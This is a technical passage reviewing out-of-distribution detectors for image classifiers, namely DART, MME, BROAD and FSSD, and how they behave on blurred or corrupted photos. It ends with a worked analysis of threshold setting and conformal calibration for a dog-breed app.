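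Adaptation seems to account for most of DART's advantage over fixed detectors. On RegNetY, using several layers instead of one raised Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on corrupted inputs by 10 points, and DART scored another 53 points higher. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 2 and 17 points. This comparison is approximate, because DART also uses a different distance and a prototype for new images. Testing DART with its prototypes frozen after the first batch, first with one layer and then with several, would separate the effect of adaptation from that of combining layers.

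Adaptation has almost no benefit on the hardest comparison, corrupted ImageNet-O images. DART's AUROC there was 66.6% on RegNetY, about one point above the best fixed detector. On ResNet-50, it was 58.8%, compared with 77.5% for Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features. DART's near-perfect results were on images of scenes, plants and textures from other collections.

DART looks for two groups in the stream, but its update rule doesn't require them to differ by class. If half of the dog photos came from a sharp camera and half from a blurred one, DART might learn to separate the cameras. An operator can test this by running DART only on photos of known dogs from two cameras and checking whether the scores separate the cameras.

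### What DART requires from the stream

Lee and colleagues' main tests use batches of 100 known and 100 new images, but few services receive new objects that often. With ImageNet images as known and iNaturalist plants as new, AUROC on ResNet-50 was 96.5% when the two were equal in number and 93.9% when 80% of the images were known, but only 70.3% when 90% were known.

Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly recovered much of this loss. AUROC was 96.2% when 90% of the images were known and 89.2% when 99% were. At the usual batch size, those five batches contain 500 OOD images, which an operator would have to collect in advance and which would have to resemble the mistaken uploads that users send. Lee and colleagues don't report results for a stream with no new objects, which may be normal for a good service, and Otsu's method would still divide the dogs in such a stream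 into two groups.

DART also works well only when the new images form a fairly compact group. Its AUROC stayed above 91% when the images came from two datasets, but fell to 68.1% when they came from all five. Lee and colleagues consider such a mixture rare in practice, which is reasonable for a fixed roadside camera but less so for an app where people might upload cat photos, receipts and screenshots.

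DART also needs known and new images to be corrupted to a similar degree. It failed almost completely when only the known images were heavily corrupted, probably because their MSP fell below that of the mildly corrupted new images. Flip correction relies on MSP to identify the known group, so it couldn't correct the reversal.

Processing one image at a time is even harder for DART. When it started with 20 balanced images and then processed images singly, its AUROC on Places was 68.7%, compared with 96.3% in batches of 200. On iNaturalist, the drop was less than two points. DART adds only 0.02% to the computation of a forward pass and stores 0.04 megabytes. Its main drawback is that it has no fixed reference, so the same photo can get different scores on different days.

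### Multiplying several detectors

A detector ensemble can instead keep all its references fixed and rely on its scores having different weaknesses. Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) combines energy, ViM, the distance from the classifier's decision boundaries, a reconstruction-error score and the distance to the nearest class mean. It computes energy on activations rescaled with SCALE, and ViM on activations modified by VRA, which suppresses small activations, caps large ones and amplifies those in between. It also doubles its confidence when the nearest class mean and the largest logit correspond to the same class.

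MME uses products, and the argument for them starts from positive confidence scores $C_1$ and $C_2$, which are higher for familiar inputs. It measures a score's quality by the gap between its two means:

$$V(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[C]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[C]$$

The key assumption is that the scores vary together at least as strongly on ID images as on OOD images:

$$\text{Cov}_{\text{ID}}(C_1,C_2) \geq \text{Cov}_{\text{OOD}}(C_1,C_2)$$

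The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Under the assumption, the covariance terms can only widen the gap, so

$$V(C_1C_2) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[C_1]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[C_2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[C_1]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[C_2]$$

Each score should also be at least as high on average for ID images. Replacing $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[C_2]$ with the smaller $\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[C_2]$ gives

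$$V(C_1C_2) \geq V(C_1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[C_2]$$

The last step rescales $C_2$ so that its OOD mean is at least 1, which makes the product's gap at least as large as $C_1$'s. The same argument applies to $C_2$.

The algebra is correct, but a larger gap between means doesn't guarantee better detection. Multiplying a score by ten makes its gap ten times larger and leaves its AUROC unchanged. A product can make detection worse while meeting every condition of the proof. Suppose $C_1$ is 3 for every dog and 2 for every cat, so its AUROC is 100%. Let $C_2$ be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability for both. The product is 1.5 or 4.5 for dogs and 1 or 3 for cats. The gap between the means is still 1, but the AUROC has fallen to 75%.

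The case for MME therefore rests on its results, all on clean images. The table compares MME with the single method that had the best average AUROC in each test. FPR95 here is most likely the share of OOD images accepted.

| Network and known classes | Best single method | Its AUROC / FPR95 | MME's AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet-1K | ASH | 92.9 / 33.2 | 94.1 / 27.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | VRA with energy | 94.2 / 27.1 | 94.3 / 26.1 |
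| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ViM | 96.6 / 16.5 | 96.9 / 15.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ViM | 91.0 / 38.4 | 92.5 / 29.0 |

The gains are worthwhile on BiT and CIFAR-100 and very small on the other two. On ViT, single methods had a lower FPR95 than MME on three of the four OOD sets, and four single methods beat it on Places. The BiT figures for VRA and ReAct are identical on every OOD set, which looks like a copying error, so VRA's true BiT result may be missing. Rakotoarivony acknowledges that the usual protocol, which chooses settings on test data, may not suit real use. However, MME's results changed by less than two points unless the settings were extreme.

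Adding more scores didn't help on ViT. Adding GEN, another score based on output probabilities, lowered AUROC from 94.28% to 93.67% and raised FPR95 from 26.1% to 29.8%. Adding NNGuide or SHE made almost no difference. Rakotoarivony argues that a score without new information can break the covariance assumption, but GEN satisfied that assumption when paired with each of the five other scores in the covariance tests. GEN may instead have added noise to the ranking, as the random score did in the example above, or had too much weight in the product.

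### Whether the assumption survives corruption

Rakotoarivony checked the covariance assumption in two ways, again without corruption. Across all 15 pairs of six detectors on ViT, covariance was higher on ImageNet than on the average OOD set. Rakotoarivony also counted how often the nearest class mean and the largest logit picked the same class. With ViT, they did so on 90% of ImageNet images and on 43% to 66% of OOD images. With BiT, agreement was 74% on ImageNet and 32% to 52% on the OOD sets.

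Blur could reduce the difference in agreement between known and new images. A sharp photo of a beagle is close to the beagle average and gets a high beagle logit, but a blurred one might be closest to the basset hound average while its largest logit is still the one for beagle. If only the known images are blurred, the nearest average and the largest logit could agree less often on them than on clean new images. If both groups are blurred, the result depends on which group loses more agreement. An operator can check by counting how often the two agree on clean and blurred photos from each group.

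The other condition, that every score must be higher on average for familiar inputs, is more likely to fail. ViM's AUROC fell far below 50% on both ImageNet networks in the joint-corruption test, which suggests that its average score was higher for unfamiliar inputs. ViM also seems to have a strong influence on MME. In Rakotoarivony's tests on ViT, changing how ViM's features were processed lowered MME's AUROC by 0.7 points, while similar changes to the boundary and reconstruction scores moved it by no more than 0.04. Under heavy corruption, ViM could therefore cause the whole product to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

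NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to stored training images, and ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis distance to KNN. *CORE* (2026) makes the related criticism that each method takes both of its signals from the same feature vector, so a problem with those features can damage both signals at once.

Lee and colleagues' results under heavy corruption only partly support this criticism. NNGuide had an AUROC of 78.1% on ResNet-50, at least 17 points above both energy and KNN. It also beat both on Swin-T. But it did worse than energy on RegNetY, worse than both on the WideResNet, and about the same as energy on ViT-Tiny. Signals from one feature vector can still complement each other, but an operator can't assume they will.

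### BROAD's density model

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built their combined detector to catch many kinds of unusual input. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $n$ normal distributions, to the list of scores $s(x)$ from existing detectors. The OOD score is high when that list is improbable:

$$S_{\text{GMM}}(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(s(x);\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i\right)$$

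They used no OOD images for this. When two scores were highly correlated on clean validation images, they kept the one that better predicted the classifier's mistakes. They then fitted ten normal distributions to a held-out set of 45,000 images, using only the correctly classified ones because misclassified images can have unusual scores even when they belong to a known class.

The full version uses eight scores, chosen separately for each network. A faster version uses five: MSP, the largest logit, energy, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer, and Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers. The table gives the AUROC in percent for separating each kind of unusual input from ordinary ImageNet images. The best single score can differ from row to row.

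| Input to detect | ViT: best single | ViT: eight scores | ViT: five scores | ResNet-50: best single | ResNet-50: eight scores | ResNet-50: five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| Deliberate attacks | 85.6 | 82.7 | 79.1 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Computer-generated images | 77.8 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Corruption | 95.6 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
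| Several known classes in one image | 72.5 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 72.3 |

The density model that combines the scores rarely beats other methods by much on any one test, but it does badly on fewer tests than any single score. On ViT, averaging Mahalanobis distance over all layers gives the best result on corruption but only 26.1% on images with several known classes. The density model avoids that failure and has a clearly better average. On ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that it gains 4.0 points over the best existing method, but in their own results its gain over SHE is only 1.9 points.

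BROAD counts corrupted images as something to detect, so high figures in that row are a drawback for an operator who wants to accept blurred images of known classes. If scores on clean and corrupted images follow normal distributions with equal spread, the five-score version's 91.6% on ViT means that a threshold flagging 5% of clean images would flag about 62% of images corrupted at severity 5, compared with about 30% for MSP. BROAD also doesn't compare corrupted new classes with corrupted known ones, so it can't show whether the combination still distinguishes the two when every photo is blurred.

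Which method detects failures better depends on whether the images are corrupted. With ViT, the five-score version separated misclassified corrupted images from correctly classified clean ones with an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 95.8% for MSP. MSP was better at detecting mistakes on clean images, at 89.2% against 85.8%. An operator whose photos are mostly undamaged would therefore catch errors somewhat less reliably after switching from MSP to the five-score version.

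The eight-score version takes 10 to 14 times as long as an ordinary forward pass, while the five-score version adds about a quarter or less to the time of that pass. The method also needs plenty of data. Ten normal distributions over five scores have 209 free parameters, too many to fit reliably on 300 photos, while a single distribution has 20. In Guille-Escuret and colleagues' eight-score tests, using one distribution instead of ten lowered the average AUROC by 1.6 points on ResNet-50 and 0.8 on ViT, so an operator with little data can start with one.

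### Choosing which scores to combine

The benefit of averaging detector scores depends on how accurate each score is and how correlated their errors are. For example, if two standardized scores each have an AUROC of 76% on blurred dogs against blurred cats, and their errors within each group are unrelated, their average reaches 84%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reaches 79%. But if the second score has an AUROC of 30%, as ViM did on RegNetY, the average falls to 55% even with unrelated errors. In this example, adding a detector that corruption has reversed lowers the AUROC by 21 points, while leaving out a useful one with unrelated errors loses only 8.

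An operator should therefore test each score alone on blurred photos of both groups before combining them, using photos that are not in the final test. MSP and a unit-length Mahalanobis distance are a reasonable first pair, because MSP uses the network's outputs and the distance uses its features. If either score falls close to 50% under a corruption that will occur in use, the other should run alone. If both still work, their standardized average is worth using only if it beats the better of the two on blurred photos without flagging more correctly labelled dogs at a threshold set on clean photos.

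## A worked case: a detector reported as robust and improved by ensembling

Feature space singularity distance (FSSD) is an OOD score from 2020. The paper that introduced it reports top results on several benchmarks, robustness to slight corruption and further gains from ensembling. It gives some evidence for each claim, but its experiments test them separately. An operator with damaged photos needs all three to hold together at a fixed threshold.

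### Measuring distance from noise

Mahalanobis distance and KNN measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. FSSD works from the opposite side. Its developers noticed that the features of OOD images gather around one point inside a trained network, which they named the feature space singularity. They locate it by running $N$ images of random noise, $u_1$ to $u_N$, through the network and averaging the features $F$ at one layer:

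$$F^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(u_i), \qquad S_{\text{FSSD}}(x) = -\lVert F(x) - F^{*} \rVert_2$$

An image far from this noise centre gets a low score and counts as familiar. The detector stores only one vector per layer and keeps no record of the training images.

The developers explain the gathering by how features move during training. A network with random weights gives fairly similar features to most images. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$ on the training images $x_i$. If the steps are small, the features of any image $x$ move at the rate

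$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial F(x_i)}, \qquad \Theta(x,x_i) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top}$$

The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a weight change made for $x_i$ also changes the features of $x$. For a new photo of a beagle, $\Theta$ is large for the training beagles, so the photo's features change along with theirs. For random noise, $\Theta$ should be small for every training image, so the features stay roughly at their initial values.

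This argument is incomplete for hard cases. A wolf shares fur, ears and a muzzle with a husky, so the updates that move the huskies' features should move the wolf's too, and the wolf should be harder for FSSD to detect than a house number. The argument also doesn't explain why a blurred beagle's features would stay near those of sharp beagles. If blur makes the beagle less similar to the training photos, its features should end up closer to the noise centre, where the cats' features also are.

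### Later evidence that OOD features gather

Later experiments showed much the same effect. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that OOD inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors than familiar inputs do. Less of the input's signal reaches the output, so the prediction drifts towards a constant that depends mostly on the network's biases. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features, which can be plotted directly. House numbers from SVHN collapsed near the origin rather than spreading along the boundaries between classes, where the classifier is also unsure.

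The effect has limits. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks that do the opposite and continue their last linear trend as inputs get stranger, so their outputs diverge. Softmax outputs can't diverge, and normalization layers keep activations bounded. FSSD's developers restrict their claim to OOD inputs of bounded size, which covers ordinary image files but might not cover raw sensor readings.

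If the noise centre lies near the origin, FSSD is almost the negative of the feature vector's length. Other detectors use that length directly. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) write that it tends to be larger for familiar inputs, and that many applications exploited this before anyone had thoroughly investigated the cause. A test of FSSD should therefore include feature length as a baseline, to show how much the noise centre adds.

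The link to feature length is worrying for damaged photos. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites reports from face recognition that the length of the feature vector reflects image quality. A poor photo of a known person would then have short features and look unfamiliar. Unit-length scaling, which helped Mahalanobis distance so much under heavy corruption, discards feature length.

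### What the benchmark table supports

FSSD's developers compared it with six other methods on six pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The deep ensemble has five networks.

| Known against OOD | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Outlier exposure | FSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 77.3 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 83.9 | 81.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
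| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 90.4 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet dogs against other ImageNet images | 88.5 | 90.8 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Sharp against blurry faces (CelebA) | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| Faces from two collections (MS-1M against IJB-C) | 60.0 | 61.3 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Bacterial DNA | 69.6 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | – | 74.8 |

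FSSD has the best AUROC on five of the six pairs and ties for first on the sixth. On the three small image benchmarks, it leads the runner-up by at most 0.6 points. These leads could be due to chance, since the table doesn't include the spread over training runs. On the other three pairs it leads by about four points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The ranking also depends on the metric. The developers report FPR80, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%, which is less demanding than FPR95. By this measure, outlier exposure does better than FSSD on the dogs (7.9% against 10.2%), and the deep ensemble does far better than FSSD on bacterial DNA (30.0% against 47.4%). The ensemble's DNA figure is odd, because a concave ROC curve through that point would have an AUROC of at least 75%, but the table gives 70.0%. Either the curve isn't concave or one of the numbers is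 wrong.

The deep ensemble improves on MSP on every pair, by 6.6 points on FashionMNIST, 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.5 on the dogs. The dog pair is most like the breed app, because the known and new images come from the same collection and differ mainly in what they show. On that pair, the ensemble took five times the training for its 0.5-point gain, while FSSD beat MSP by 4.6 points with one network.

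*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) independently tested the baselines on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which gives some idea of how reliable they are. With a WideResNet, it got 93.9% for MSP, 96.0% for a deep ensemble, 96.4% for ODIN and 98.4% for Mahalanobis distance. The methods rank in the same order as in FSSD's table, but MSP scores four points higher, probably in part because the network is different, so the ensemble's gain over MSP is 2.1 points rather than 3.8.

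A high result on SVHN is also weak evidence of performance on harder OOD images. In *Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation*, Huang, van Amersfoort and Gal (2021) tested three versions of Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, averaging over five networks. They did not test FSSD, although Huang had also led that work. The marginal version ignores the classes and measures distance from the average of all training features.

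| Score | SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 75.8 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 60.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.4 | 91.0 |

The marginal version loses 36 points when CIFAR-100 replaces SVHN. Like FSSD, it uses one centre and no class labels, although the centre is different. FSSD might do much better on CIFAR-100, as its result on the dogs suggests, but we can't infer that from its 99.5% on SVHN.

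### Tuning the layer weights on the OOD source

The figures for FSSD come from a layer ensemble. With $F_k$ for the features at layer $k$ and $F_k^*$ for that layer's noise centre, the score is

$$S_{\text{FSSD-ens}}(x) = -\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert F_k(x) - F_k^{*} \rVert_2$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each layer counts. The developers tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each pair of known and OOD datasets, so the detector tested on house numbers had already been tuned on images of house numbers. OpenOOD later tried to prevent this leakage. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) both left the layer-weighted form of Mahalanobis distance out of their main comparisons because fitting its weights requires OOD images. MSP and the deep ensemble have no such weights to fit, so the comparison in the table puts them at a disadvantage.

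This probably inflated FSSD's results more in some rows than in others. On SVHN the effect looks small. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the validation set was a held-out part of CIFAR-10, and Mahalanobis distance still reached 98.4%, within a point of its 99.1% in FSSD's table, which leaves little room for a leak to help.

The effect could be much larger where the OOD images are harder to detect. FSSD's developers plotted its scores layer by layer. House numbers score differently from CIFAR-10 images at every layer, while dogs and other ImageNet images score differently only in the later layers. A detector for the dogs should therefore give the early layers little weight, but an operator who doesn't know what users will upload can't learn this from OOD images.

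Huang and colleagues tested a comparable choice. They split the last features of a CIFAR-10 network into a part that carries information about the classes and a part that doesn't, then computed Mahalanobis distance on each. The part without class information did slightly better on SVHN (98.1% against 96.1%) but much worse on CIFAR-100 (76.1% against 90.5%). Someone who knew which OOD images to expect could therefore choose the better part, a difference of two points on SVHN and 14 on CIFAR-100.

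Adding the two scores with equal weights gave 98.4% on SVHN and 90.0% on CIFAR-100, which kept nearly all of the benefit without using OOD images to choose the weights. An equal-weight version of FSSD might also lose little, but FSSD combines many layers instead of two complementary parts, and the early layers could outweigh the rest.

The problem is worst when a method trains on the OOD set itself. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained classifiers with SVHN as the example of OOD data. Two of the methods then detected SVHN perfectly, but their results on other OOD sets were inconsistent and much worse than with more varied training outliers. FSSD adjusts only its settings, not the network, so it has far less capacity to memorize what SVHN's house numbers look like, but it has the same kind of dependence on one source.

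An operator could avoid it by borrowing from *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, which makes artificial OOD images from the known ones and picks the block of the network where the two differ most in feature norm. The artificial images would need realistic sharpness and noise, because otherwise the selection would favour blocks that respond to corruption.

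### The test behind the claim of robustness

FSSD's developers tested its robustness by adding noise to both the ID and OOD images and measuring how well each detector still separated them. They used Gaussian noise and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) at several levels, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on the dogs against other ImageNet images. They trained the networks and tuned the settings on clean images only. FSSD's curves stay high as the noise increases, while those of some of the other detectors decline.

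This is a joint-corruption test, the right design for a camera that damages every photo it takes. Tuning on clean images was also right, although those images came from the same OOD source as the test. Including dogs means it tests more than surface differences. The claim is also modest, since the developers limit it to slight corruption.

However, it covers only two corruptions, both of them noise, so the curves don't show the effect of blur, fog or JPEG compression. In 2026 tests, Lee and colleagues found that noise and blur weaken different layers, so it is risky to extend a result from one to the other. The developers also published the results only as curves, so a reader can't check a small loss or compare it with the spread between networks.

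FSSD may hold up where Mahalanobis distance fails because it measures distance from a noise centre. In the earlier one-feature example, clean dogs were around 0 and clean cats around −3, and a score based on distance from the dogs collapsed when corruption added 3 to both. If the score is distance from a noise centre at −3, the same corruption moves both groups further from the centre and keeps them in order, with an AUROC of 98.3% instead of 3.3%. But if corruption subtracts 3, the dogs land on the noise centre, the cats move past it, and FSSD's AUROC falls to 3.3%. So FSSD is weak to shifts in a different direction from Mahalanobis distance, and tests on real images are needed to find which direction a given corruption takes.

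A steady AUROC would still leave the false-alarm rate open. Suppose that clean dogs lie on average 10 units from the noise centre and clean cats 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator flags everything closer than 8.36 units, which catches 5% of the dogs. Noise then pulls all features towards the centre by the same percentage:

| Reduction in every distance | AUROC | Dogs flagged |
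|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 67% |

As with the fixed shift in the invented example, the AUROC curve would be flat even though two thirds of the dogs went to manual review. The published curves are compatible with this scenario and also with no shift.

### The separate test on ImageNet-C

Another experiment in the same paper gives a hint about which of these is closer to the truth. Unlike the robustness test, it measured how well the detectors could tell corrupted ImageNet images from clean ones, over 16 corruption types and five severity levels. FSSD had the highest average AUROC at every level and varied least between corruption types. Every detector did better as the corruption got heavier.

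Its developers count this as a success because they treat the corrupted images as OOD. For an operator who wants the detector to accept blurred images of dogs, the same result is a warning, as are the corruption results in BROAD.

The blurry faces in the benchmark table allow a rough estimate for real blur. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the sharp faces would flag about 30% of the blurry ones with FSSD and about 20% with MSP. The assumption seems acceptable here, since it also predicts the reported FPR80 of both detectors to within a point. If the operator wants blurry faces accepted, FSSD would produce about 50% more false alarms on them than MSP. If the operator wants them flagged, FSSD would catch more than MSP but still miss most of them.

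The developers offer two reasons why no method did well on the faces. CelebA's "blurry" labels may be unclear, or blur in real photos may be harder to detect than simulated blur. If either is right, the ImageNet-C results overstate both how well FSSD works as a quality check and how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary phone photos.

### What ensembling added

The FSSD paper uses "ensemble" for two arrangements. One is a weighted sum over layers, which is part of the detector in the main results. The paper attributes the sum's success to the diversity of the layers. The plots of scores at each layer show that the layers behave differently, but not that they make different mistakes on the same images, which averaging requires. In the dog experiment, the early layers barely separate the two groups, so the gain there may come more from choosing weights that suppress unhelpful layers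 than from adding layers.

FSSD's developers also averaged scores over several separately trained networks, for MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and FSSD, and found that this improved FSSD. The effect is believable, but there isn't much left to gain on the easy pairs, since FSSD already reaches 99.5% on SVHN. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an ensemble raised the result for Mahalanobis distance on the same pair from 98.4% to 98.7%. The developers mention that ensembling FSSD takes little computation, but that is true only of the score, not of the extra networks.

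The corruption curves compare detectors with one another, and the network-ensemble results come from a separate experiment, so neither shows whether an ensemble recovers the performance lost to corruption.

### Re-testing FSSD

No independent re-test of FSSD seems to have appeared in the six years since. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) appears to cite it as an example of Euclidean distance, and *Proto-OOD* (2024) appears to cite it for the idea that OOD features cluster. Both citations describe the method and add no evidence that it works. Other experiments provide better support for clustering, but even if OOD features do cluster, FSSD could still be no better than plain feature length.

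The developers released their code, and an operator can add FSSD to the corruption grid without retraining anything. The most informative test would standardize each layer's distance on clean known images and then weight the layers equally. It would compare this version with feature length alone, Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features, and FSSD with weights tuned on some other OOD source. Blur and compression should be tested before noise because the original curves leave them out. If FSSD keeps its AUROC on blurred and compressed images but flags many more correctly labelled dogs, it is a good image-quality check but a poor detector for this app.

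## Setting the threshold and deciding whether to deploy

The corruption tests used a threshold that flags 5% of clean dog photos, which is only a convention. Before deployment, the operator has to choose a rate based on how harmful each kind of error is, how many photos people can review, and how often users upload something other than a dog.

### What flags are worth when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose the breed app receives 10,000 photos a day and 1% of them don't show a dog. The table compares the invented detector from the corruption test on a clear day and on a day when blur adds 1 to every score. The threshold is 1.645 on both days.

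| | Clear day | Blurred day |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dogs caught, out of 100 | 91 | 99 |
| Dogs flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 2,569 |
| Photos to review | 586 | 2,668 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15.6% | 3.7% |

The AUROC is 98.3% on both the clear day and the blurred day, but reviewers open about six photos for each non-dog they find on the clear day and 27 on the blurred day.

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Bates, Candès and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate when every flag leads to a costly review. This rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are actually familiar, and on the clear day it is about 84%. To make half of the flags correct, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 2.45, and the detector would then catch only 71 of the 100 non-dogs. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the base rate. If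 10% of uploads were non-dogs, 67% of flags would be correct at the original threshold. An operator can estimate the base rate by checking random uploads, but finding ten non-dogs in 1,000 uploads is consistent with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

If a missed non-dog costs $R$ times as much as an unnecessary review, the average cost per upload, measured in reviews, is

$$C(\lambda) = \pi R\,P(\text{miss}) + (1-\pi)\,P(\text{false alarm})$$

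where $\pi$ is the share of OOD uploads and $\lambda$ is the threshold. For the invented detector on clear days with $\pi = 1\%$, the cheapest threshold is

$$\lambda = 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{99}{R}$$

The usual 5% false-alarm rate is best when $R$ is about 64. If $R$ is 10, the best threshold is 2.26, which flags 1.2% of familiar inputs (dogs) and misses 23% of unfamiliar ones (non-dogs). If $R$ is 1,000, as it might be for a medical device, the best threshold is 0.73, which flags 23% of familiar inputs and misses 1% of unfamiliar ones.

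The same costs determine whether the detector is worth running. At the 1.645 threshold, running it costs less than having no detector if $R$ is above 5.4 on the clear day, but only if $R$ is above 26 on the blurred day. An operator with an $R$ of 10 would save money by switching this detector off when the photos are blurred.

Review capacity sets another limit. A team that can check about 300 photos a day needs a threshold of about 2.0, which misses 16% of non-dogs. If the operator can tolerate missing no more than 10%, no threshold meets both limits, and the detector fails even without blur. The operator also has to plan for blurred photos, since the same threshold flags about 1,570 dogs on the blurred day.

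### Setting the threshold on held-out photos

The threshold should be set on photos of dogs that were not used to train the classifier or fit the detector. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested thresholds set on training data in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Thresholds chosen to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on test data.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold with a guarantee on false alarms. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to OOD scores. Given $n$ held-out photos $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the conformal p-value of a new photo is

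$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \geq S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags the photo if $p(x) \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 calibration photos and an $\alpha$ of 5%, it flags every photo that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. The method works with any OOD score and makes no assumption about the shape of its distribution.

The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes the same criticism of earlier conformal detectors. The true rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$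 rounded down. For a target of 5%, this gives the following ranges:

| Calibration photos | Range that holds the true false-alarm rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.4% to 5.6% |

False-alarm rates measured on real scores vary about as much as the Beta distribution predicts. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which tests a detector of deliberately altered images, 100 calibration images and a 5% target gave false-alarm rates with a mean of 5.25% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with a predicted 2.1 points.

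An operator who needs more certainty can use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 photos, using the 41st-highest score instead of the 50th gives about a 90% chance that the true rate is at most 5%. In the invented example, this lowers the average catch rate on clean photos by less than two points. Novello and colleagues apply a similar correction to AUROC and FPR95 so that a small test set is unlikely to make a detector look better than it is.

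Conformal calibration doesn't protect against blur, because it assumes that the calibration photos and new photos are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Sharp calibration photos and blurred uploads are not exchangeable, so the 26% false-alarm rate on the blurred day doesn't contradict the 5% guarantee. *ConfHit* (2026) cites versions that allow for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones. This requires an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of input has become. If every calibration photo is sharp, no weighting can make the set represent blurred uploads.

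Calibration on known classes also controls only false alarms. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticize benchmarks that choose a new threshold for every OOD dataset, because a deployed detector has one threshold for everything. They set thresholds for two detectors on CIFAR-10 to give 5% false alarms and measured how many images each missed on three OOD sets:

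| Detector | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN scenes | SVHN house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

ODIN let half of the house numbers through despite an AUROC of 89.9% on them. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead chose its threshold using CIFAR-100 images, ODIN missed 17.0% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of familiar images. An operator should therefore set the threshold on known classes and use several kinds of OOD photos only to check how many the detector misses.

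### Thresholds for damaged photos

The simplest fix is to include mildly damaged photos of dogs in the calibration set. This requires a realistic estimate of how damaged users' photos will be. Another option is to set separate thresholds for sharp and blurred photos, which requires a way to tell them apart when a photo arrives.

The table compares these options for the invented detector when blur adds 1 to every score. The mixed calibration set is half sharp and half blurred.

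| Threshold | Sharp dogs flagged | Blurred dogs flagged | Sharp cats missed | Blurred cats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on sharp dogs | 5% | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| Set on the mixed set | 1% | 9% | 25% | 5% |
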